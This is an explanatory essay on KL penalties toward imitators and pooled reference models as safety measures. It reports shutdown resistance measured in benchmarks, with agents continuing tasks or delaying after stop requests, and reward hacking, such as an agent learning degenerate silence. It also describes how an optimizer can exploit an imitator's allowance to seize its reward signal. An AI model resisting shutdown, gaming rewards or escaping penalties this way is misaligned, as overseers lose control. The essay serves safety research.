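More data would shrink the 1% error in familiar situations. The theorem is about unfamiliar ones.

### What a careful imitator has to allow

An ideal Bayesian imitator assigns a prior weight to each of many models of the person, raises the weights of models that predicted the person's actions well, and predicts using the weighted average of all the models. Cohen and colleagues study the most thorough version, Solomonoff induction, which includes every model that a computer program can express and halves a model's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but theorists use it as an idealization of careful prediction.

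For any model in this collection that imitates the person well, the collection also contains a modified version. The modified version behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the first failure of a backup server, and from then on pursues maximum reward. Both versions have made the same predictions so far, so the data cannot distinguish them. The modified version has less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, it has about a millionth of the original's weight.

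A one-in-a-million allowance hardly matters when someone only samples from the imitator. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the main arguments that imitation alone could cause human extinction. The danger comes from an optimizer that searches for the allowance and uses it.

A hypothetical example illustrates the penalty for departing from the imitator. After a new event, the imitator gives a weight of one in a million to a model that always takes some unwanted action, and the rest to an ordinary model that takes it with 1% probability at each step. The agent takes the action at every step.

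| Unwanted actions in a row | KL from the ordinary model alone (nats) | KL from the imitator (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 461 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 4,605 | 13.8 |

Each unwanted action is evidence for the model that predicted it. By the fourth, the imitator predicts that the agent will continue, so continuing adds almost no penalty. Suppose the action earns 0.1 more reward each time than the alternative, and β is 1. With the ordinary model as the reference, the penalty for each action is far larger than the extra reward. With the imitator as the reference, the best policy for a 100-step task has about a 2% chance of taking the action at all 100 steps. For a 200-step task, the chance of taking it at all 200 is more than 99%.

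### The theorem

The general result applies to any computable reward function and any event that happens for the first time. After the event, some policy earns as close to the maximum reward as one likes, and its divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life is at most

Δ = K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits

Each K is the length of the shortest program for a task: computing the reward, recognizing the event, and specifying how much reward to aim for. The constant d covers the code that joins these parts. (The bound as printed is about twice as large as the one the proof gives.)

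The proof follows the argument about modified models. A program can search for a policy that reaches the target. Each model in the collection has a modified version that switches to that policy after the event and has at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Together, the modified versions hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore assigns any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the policy assigns it, so the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is at most Δ bits.

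This last step limits the ratio for every sequence, not just on average. The limit that a quantilizer with q = 2^−Δ places on whole sequences therefore also allows the policy. If Δ is 20, this is the limit for a quantilizer that samples from the best millionth of the imitator's behavior, so changing the type of soft optimizer does not remove the problem.

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure maximum reward by taking control of its reward signal. "Add up the rewards" is a very short program, so K(reward) is small. Only a tight limit on lifetime divergence would then rule out this strategy, even if the people in the data would never do anything like it.

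More data helps surprisingly little, because Δ does not depend directly on how much the imitator has seen. As experience accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular time step is always a new event, and some very late time steps, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions. An agent can imitate faithfully until such a moment and still have its whole budget left. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on huge datasets.

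Other measures of distance can be worse than KL, which at least rules out actions the reference never takes. A limit of 0.1 on total variation distance lets an agent move 10% of its probability to the highest-reward action even if a perfect reference never takes it.

The theorem shows that a low-penalty, high-reward policy exists, but not that training would find it. It also describes an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model.

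### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Their 2024 experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model then close to the state of the art. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

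Mixtral also served as the reference. The agent's architecture enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Cohen and colleagues chose a budget after failing to tune the usual fixed penalty per token. The reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning anything.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are short, so more of them fit into a conversation. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the pattern. Mixtral then assigned a higher probability to silence, so each further empty turn used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which used part of the budget only once and made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it did not have enough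 budget to change the spacing, and it achieved silence less reliably.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the agent with less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 85% | Base model, 71% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 89% | Base model, 96% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82% | 10-nat agent, 86% |

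A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and web text does contain blank templates and broken transcripts. They also point out that silence is simple in its own right, whereas the policy in the theorem is simple because it maximizes the reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an optimizer can steer an imitator into simple behavior within a small budget, but it does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple.

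### Total divergence and divergence per token

Per-token divergences add up over an answer, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) sets out. An average of only 0.08 nats per token comes to about 20 nats over 256 tokens, the total at which agents gave empty replies. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total the same, the 20-nat agents gave empty replies more often than before and the 10-nat agents about as often, even though the average per token had halved. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total.

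Later measurements also show that averages can mislead. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The two versions gave nearly the same probabilities at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. The differences were largest, on average, near the start of an answer. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gains from training, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers erased them. The study is about correct reasoning, but a few early tokens could steer an answer toward harmful behavior by the same mechanism.

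Many developers have dropped the KL penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still claim in the published version of their paper that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularized to a predictive base model. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey from two months earlier, lists several recipes for reasoning models that omit the penalty. One of them, *DAPO* (2025), omits it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from where it started. *DAPO* also uses rewards from checking final answers, which it describes as harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Models trained without the penalty are not held to any reference, well chosen or not.

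Where developers keep the KL penalty, its value depends on the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped greatly with an ordinary reward model but made results worse with one trained to give cautious scores. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested seven penalty strengths, starting at zero. The strongest preserved the quality of the base model's answers, but the score for following instructions rose only from 22.2 to 23.0. A method that corrects the reward reached 28.8 at about the same quality. Ackermann and colleagues also got better results from gradient regularization than from a KL penalty. None of these studies separates the limits caused by faults in the imitator from those caused by faults in the reward.

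### Imitators that are too confident

Real neural networks can also fail in the opposite way. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts in simulated robot tasks. Each network predicted an average action and a spread around it. Away from the demonstrations, where uncertainty should have been highest, the spread collapsed toward zero.

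The KL penalty grows with the inverse square of that spread. If the agent's average action is one unit from the imitator's, reducing the spread from 1 to 0.1 raises that part of the penalty from 0.5 to 50 nats. The penalty therefore keeps the agent closest to the imitator where the imitator's predictions are least reliable, and training becomes slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the networks with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose predictions spread out away from the data, and the agents then learned much better.

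A wider spread also weakens the penalty in unfamiliar states, and the theorem relies on this kind of allowance. With one probability distribution as the reference, a designer can either hold the agent to a guess or give it more freedom. Neither option distinguishes a person who acts unpredictably from one whose behavior the imitator has not yet learned.

### Taking the minimum over plausible demonstrators

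*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), describes an imitator that makes this distinction and asks for help when it does not know. At each step it works as follows:

1. Rank the models of the demonstrator (the person it imitates) by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
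3. Give each action the smallest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to act.

Cohen and colleagues propose this minimum as the reference for a KL penalty. Call the minimum ν and the demonstrator's true policy μ. If μ is one of the models that step 2 keeps, then ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action, and so

KL(π ‖ ν) − KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(a) · ln( μ(a)/ν(a) ) ≥ 0

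A penalty toward the minimum is therefore at least as strict as a penalty toward the demonstrator. An action that the demonstrator never takes has zero probability under the minimum, so any policy that takes it has an infinite penalty. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Suppose that after a new event the imitator has two models left, one with nearly all the weight that always asks before deleting a file, and one with a weight of one in a million that always deletes. The Bayesian average allows whatever either model allows, so a divergence of 13.8 nats from it is enough for the agent to delete any number of files. The minimum allows only what both models allow, which here is nothing. The imitator therefore hands the decision to the demonstrator, who asks before deleting, and this rules out the second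 model. From then on the imitator can act alone. This rule is the unnormalized minimum from the comparison of pooling rules, applied to several hypotheses about one person, except that the imitator asks for help instead of abstaining.

The guarantee assumes that the true policy is among the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic, and that α is small enough. The true policy stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires an α of at most one in 100 million. The designer does not normally know w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to estimate it.

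### How often the agent asks for help

An imitator that always asked for help would be safe and useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking, θ, falls over time. If there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

A · α⁻³ · ( 24/w + 12 )

This is weaker than it looks because θ is cubed. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop completely.

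Their toy example did far better than the bound, which is about 10⁵⁰ with equal prior weights. An imitator with about half a million models learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, about 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation, and no client ever quit.

Asking also adds some risk over long sequences. The imitator itself takes an action with at most the demonstrator's probability, but when it asks, the demonstrator may take the same action, so together they take it up to 1 + θ times as often as the demonstrator alone. If θ is 10%, this factor can compound to 117 over 50 decisions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely, but their bound shrinks very slowly as the events become rarer.

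In comments on michaelcohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned how many requests the imitator would need to make. Suppose there are N equally likely models and each false one predicts correctly except at its own critical moment. The imitator has to ask the demonstrator at every such moment, so the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w. Cohen agreed that no bound could beat this in the worst case, but found the case far-fetched because one answer usually eliminates a large share of the models.

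Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm for the deterministic case that asks for help only when the harmful models have enough weight to change the decision. The number of requests depends mainly on the ratio of the harmful models' prior weight to the true model's. Christiano thought this ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, since the true model would need to take only 100 more bits to specify than the harmful ones, out of perhaps a trillion. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler, because a model that imitates faithfully and then betrays its user has to contain a faithful imitation. Christiano replied that a part of a program can take longer to specify than the whole. For example, a short program can run another program that generates the long one. Whether the agent can ask for help rarely enough to be practical depends on this question, which nobody has settled.

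### Handing control to a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, apply the same caution to the agent's beliefs about the world. Their agent maximizes reward under a Solomonoff-style prior. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected total discounted reward falls to −1 or lower.

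In the theorem about imitators, an optimizer benefits because a simple new event could always change how the person behaves. Here such an event could always bring the reward −L, so the agent yields when one occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the optimizing part of the agent never brings about a given simple event before a mentor has.

The expected number of steps on which the agent yields for safety is at most L/(1−γ) · ln(1/w), where γ is the discount factor and w is now the prior weight of the true environment. The logarithm makes this bound much better than the pessimistic imitator's. But L must double to cover events that take one more bit to describe, which doubles the bound. The agent also hands control to mentors at random times to learn from them, though for a shrinking share of the time.

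With several mentors, the agent avoids only what all of them avoid. Any one mentor can set a precedent, so the agent can draw on the union of their behaviors, and no mentor has a veto. The agent is incomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation. It avoids good novelties along with bad ones. It might also build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

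### Several open-minded imitators

Cohen and colleagues analyze a single imitator, so the following extension to several is an inference from their theorem and the algebra of combined penalties. Suppose two Bayesian imitators learned from different people, an event is new to both, and the same simple, unwanted policy diverges from each by only 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. If divergence from each imitator is penalized with strength β, the total penalty is 27.7β instead of 13.9β. Doubling β for one imitator would have the same effect, and dividing a fixed total strength between the two would leave the penalty at 13.9β. The agent incurs the penalty only once, while the reward accumulates. If the policy earns an extra 0.1 per step and β is 1, the extra reward offsets the penalty after about 280 steps instead of 140.

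Disagreement between the imitators could favor the unwanted policy. If they differ slightly about ordinary behavior, so that G is 0.98 at each step, any compromise between them adds about 0.04β to the penalty per step. Once the agent has established the simple pattern, both imitators predict it and the disagreement disappears. Under these assumptions, the simple policy has the lower total penalty after about 690 steps, even if it earns no extra reward. The imitators might also learn to predict the compromise, but a humanlike compromise is a much more complicated pattern.

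Different training data does help when an event is new to one imitator but familiar to the other, because the second has already seen how people respond to it. The optimizer therefore needs an event that neither has seen, and such events take longer to describe. However, the result about slow growth also applies to the imitators' pooled experience, so the longer description makes the optimizer's task harder but not prohibitively hard.

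Taking the minimum of the two imitators' final predictions would not create a veto either, because the smaller of two probabilities near one in a million is still positive. A veto requires taking the minimum over the separate models inside an imitator, before the imitator averages them.

Nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a large language model. One approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives to an action. Cohen and colleagues say this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility about the demonstrator. Suppose that in a new situation, all five networks in an ensemble wrongly give a high probability to the demonstrator deleting a file. The lowest probability is then still high, and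 the agent deletes the file without asking.

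## Choosing references: shared faults and vetoed safe actions

The five networks in the last example fail because they all make the same mistake. When references agree too little, the agent instead has few good actions left. A designer therefore needs references that agree on good actions and disagree on bad ones.

### A fault that every reference shares

Suppose two references each do something harmful 5% of the time. The table gives the probability of harm under the main pooling rules, with equal weights and no reward. In the last column, each reference takes its own harmful action 4.99% of the time and the other's 0.01% of the time.

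| Pooling rule | Same harmful action, same good actions | Same harmful action, half the good behavior in common | Different harmful actions, same good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean, normalized | 5% | 9.5% | 0.47% |
| Minimum, normalized | 5% | 9.5% | 0.02% |
| Minimum, otherwise abstain | 5% | 5% | 0.02% |

If two references each take a harmful action 5% of the time, any mean of those probabilities is also 5%, and normalizing can only raise it. Multiplying the probabilities and then normalizing can give a lower or higher figure. If both references put the other 95% on the same good action, the product takes the harmful action 0.28% of the time. If they spread it evenly over 95 good actions, the product takes the harmful action 21% of the time. No rule that always acts can guarantee much less than 5% from these probabilities alone, because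 they are the same whether the action is harmful or just unusual.

A rate of 5% can also mean that a reference always takes the harmful action in one situation out of 20 and never takes it in the others. If two such references fail independently, both fail in 0.25% of situations, and in the rest at least one vetoes the harmful action. If they fail in the same situations, the second reference's veto never helps. The benefit of a second reference therefore depends on how often real models fail together.

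### How often language models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the agreement remains when the developers differ. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

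More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, after correcting for chance agreement and comparing only models from different developers.

Shared errors limit how much voting helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A veto, by contrast, lets an error through only if every model makes it. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a veto could in principle have stopped nearly every error. But it would also have blocked the right answer whenever a single model ruled it out.

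Even a veto would often have failed on harder material. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 difficult medical cases, and all seven failed on 11 of them, usually in the same way. No system expressed doubt or declined to answer on any case it failed.

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades in N-version programming, which runs several programs written to the same specification and takes a majority vote. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When a single model wrote all the solutions, the share was below 30%.

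In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 programs written by AI agents on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Every agent worked from the same specification, and many of the shared failures came from its hard or ambiguous parts, so a more varied set of agents might not have avoided them. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

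Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement reflects similarity between the models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that two unrelated models will both tend to miss hard questions. When they allowed for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially and in some cases became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake common to all the models counted as difficulty. For example, OpenAI's models seemed unrelated to each other when analyzed alone, and their similarity appeared only after Jo and colleagues added other companies' models.

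This dispute matters less for a veto than for research on model similarity. If every reference gives a harmful action a substantial probability, the veto won't block it, whether the references learned the mistake from the same data or the situation is confusing. The cause does affect the remedy, because training the references on different data may correct a learned mistake but won't make a confusing situation clear.

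Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared 25 models on 100 such prompts and found that different models' answers were 71% to 82% similar in meaning on average. They warn that an ensemble of models may not be truly diverse. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that this measure overstates convergence. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that addressed the same prompt with different ideas passed the first study's threshold for similarity. The original pairs of answers passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

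References that give long answers with similar meanings can still have little overlap, because they can veto each other's answers over wording alone, as in the tests of consensus sampling. When actions are short, such as a command to delete a file, good choices are more likely to survive pooling, but so are the faults the references share.

Nearly all of these studies measured errors of knowledge or reasoning, and models may share harmful tendencies more or less often than they share wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues expect the amount of overlap to depend on the type of risk. For example, an attacker might train a model to misbehave when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. If consensus sampling used five models and assumed that three were safe, the attacker would have to train at least three of them to respond to the same phrase. But some prompts that bypass safety training work on many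 models at once, and agreement gives little protection against those.

### Making references differ where it matters

Developers can train references on separate data, as in the copyright method. This works best when they know which material causes the fault and can exclude it from at least one reference's training data. Splitting the data also means that each reference learns from less of it, and the references are likely to overlap less on good answers too.

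Using models from different developers is easier, but it is weak evidence that they will fail independently. Ron and colleagues note that even agents from competing companies may have learned from the same text or descend from related models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose measuring how much models differ instead. They collected open-ended answers from 38 models and tested how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately, correcting for how often each character appeared. The more two models' answers differed on this measure, the fewer errors the models shared on ten unrelated benchmarks. The score for shared errors beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the answers' meaning showed no such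 trend. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

Prompting one model in several ways is probably the least effective way to get several references, though it is the easiest. Nogueira and colleagues found that the benefit of voting depended much more on the choice of models than on the prompt or the programming language. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting makes open-ended answers more varied, but variety among good answers doesn't help a veto, because it only reduces the overlap between the references.

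Goel and colleagues say that making a model less similar to others without harming its abilities is a challenging open problem. More specifically, a veto needs references that differ on harmful actions and little else. Fine-tuning copies of one model on different examples may come closest, because the copies start with a high overlap. But they also start with the same faults, and any fault the fine-tuning doesn't correct will remain in all of them.

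Another option is a narrow reference that imitates a few trusted people at one job, such as database operators who always ask before deleting anything. It may be an excellent guide to deletion, but it will veto most work outside that job by giving it a low probability. The designer could apply this reference's penalty only to commands that delete data. The agent could then still do other work, but its safety would depend on a rule that recognizes every such command.

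### A reference that rarely resists shutdown

Shutdown is a good case for a veto because models differ widely in how often they resist it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming tasks and gave each model a way to check that a request was genuine. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. On a set of command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.3%.

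The next table uses these two rates as probabilities in a single decision between stopping and continuing. The last column gives the extra reward for continuing that would make the agent equally likely to stop or continue. β is the total penalty strength.

| Reference | Continues after the request | Reward advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen only | 11.7% | 2.0β |
| GPT-5.6-Sol only | 0.3% | 5.8β |
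| Geometric mixture of both | 2.0% | 3.9β |

Adding GPT-5.6-Sol as a reference would reduce resistance to about a sixth of Qwen's rate, though using GPT-5.6-Sol alone would reduce it further. These rates are averages, and Qwen failed to stop far more often when the request came near the start of the task (21.6%) than near the end (2.9%). The mixture would also continue in any situation where both references would.

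Agents that resist shutdown usually do so without openly refusing. In tests without the signature check, 77% of the responses that failed to comply neither refused nor asked for a delay, and mostly continued the task. The reference therefore has to assign low probability to ordinary commands once someone has asked the agent to stop. An imitation of programmers probably would not do this if its training data contained no shutdown requests.

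A reference can also stop too readily. Without the signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine requests on the command-line tasks, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests planted in files. Qwen stopped for none of the fake requests but ignored 47.5% of the genuine ones. By the same calculation as before, a geometric mixture of the two would ignore 16% of genuine requests. Pooling can only compromise between these errors, because neither model can tell who sent the request. With the signature check, which supplies that information, the share of genuine requests ignored fell from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen and from 23% to zero for Anthropic's Fable 5.

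Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models stop when asked. They note that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking.

### A reference that vetoes stopping

The same arithmetic can also make an agent harder to stop. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play a game in which they could take a reward or wait. In some trials the user told the model to wait although taking the reward had the higher payoff, which tested whether the user could stop it. In others the user told it to take the reward although waiting had the higher payoff, which tested whether the user could exploit it. Seven models mostly obeyed both instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 always waited, so the user could stop them but not exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly chose the higher payoff whatever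 the user said.

Suppose a designer combines Opus 4.6, which waited in one of the 20 trials where the user told it to, with Opus 4.7, which waited in all 20. If Opus 4.7 would always wait, it gives taking zero probability, so the geometric mixture always waits too. If its true rate of waiting is 95%, the two references cancel out and the mixture waits half the time. If its true rate is 83%, the lowest rate reasonably consistent with 20 out of 20, the mixture waits 34% of the time. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish these cases. A designer who can read the model's output probabilities could calculate the rate directly, but many companies don't provide them.

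Stricter pooling rules make this worse. If one reference would stop 95% of the time and the other 0.1%, the geometric mixture stops 12% of the time and the normalized minimum only 2%.

Similarly, caps on probability restrict how often the agent takes an action, but they can't make it take a different one. With Qwen and GPT-5.6-Sol, the unnormalized minimum continues 0.3% of the time, stops 88.3%, and abstains 11.4%. If the designers program the agent to shut down whenever it abstains, it stops 99.7% of the time. This works because the user wanted the agent to do nothing. If safety required the agent to do something, such as warn someone about a fault or finish a backup, shutting down would not help, and the designers would have to require that action separately.

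### Abstaining in the middle of a task

Kalai and colleagues treat abstaining as safe by definition. That is reasonable for a chatbot, since the user just gets no answer. But an agent that abstains halfway through a job may leave a system in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to update a database, and its references overlap by 0.98 at each step. The database is locked during steps 21 to 25. With the unnormalized minimum, the agent abstains at some point in 64% of runs, and in 6.4% of runs it abstains while the database is locked. The risk bound doesn't cover this harm, because it counts only the outputs the agent returns.

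Designers could compare the references on the whole plan before the agent starts, though this would reduce the overlap between them. They could also have the agent undo its changes or call a person whenever it abstains. Either fallback would need testing in advance, and calling a person helps only if someone can respond in time.

Shutdown requests raise the same problem. In one of the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed stopping because it hadn't yet submitted a fix it had finished. A short delay can sometimes be safer, but a model that may delay whenever it sees a reason is harder to control. The tests can't show whether delaying was better than stopping at once, because they didn't run the commands that the models proposed on these tasks.

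### Whether to add another reference

The main argument for using several references comes from Kalai and colleagues, who consider it more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify any particular one. Computer engineers use similar reasoning when they run copies of a server in case some fail. Goel and colleagues argue more broadly that combining safety measures gives more protection when their benefits are uncorrelated. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that independence need not be complete, since voting among programs cut failures by about two-thirds even though the programs often failed together.

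The clearest drawback of using several references is that the agent can become less competent. The vote on Colombian law did worse than the best model alone, and a veto can block a good action if even one reference considers it unlikely. Each extra reference also takes computing time and needs a weight, its own tests, and a conversion if its vocabulary differs. Nogueira and colleagues note that high costs and correlated failures kept N-version programming confined to a few high-assurance uses. AI has lowered the cost of writing extra versions, but their failures are still correlated.

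False confidence may be the more serious danger. *ClinEdge* concludes that a second vendor does not provide a second opinion when both systems miss the same thing. Tieman and Markou likewise warn that an extra reviewer with the same weaknesses adds no real redundancy. Designers who trust several references too much may use a weaker penalty or less monitoring than they would with one, which could make the agent less safe.

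A new reference is therefore worth adding only if it addresses a particular fault. The designer should check that it gives the harmful action a much lower probability than the existing references do, because otherwise it adds little protection, however different its developer or training data. The designer should also check that it gives the good alternatives a reasonable probability, because otherwise it is likely to veto actions that the agent should take.
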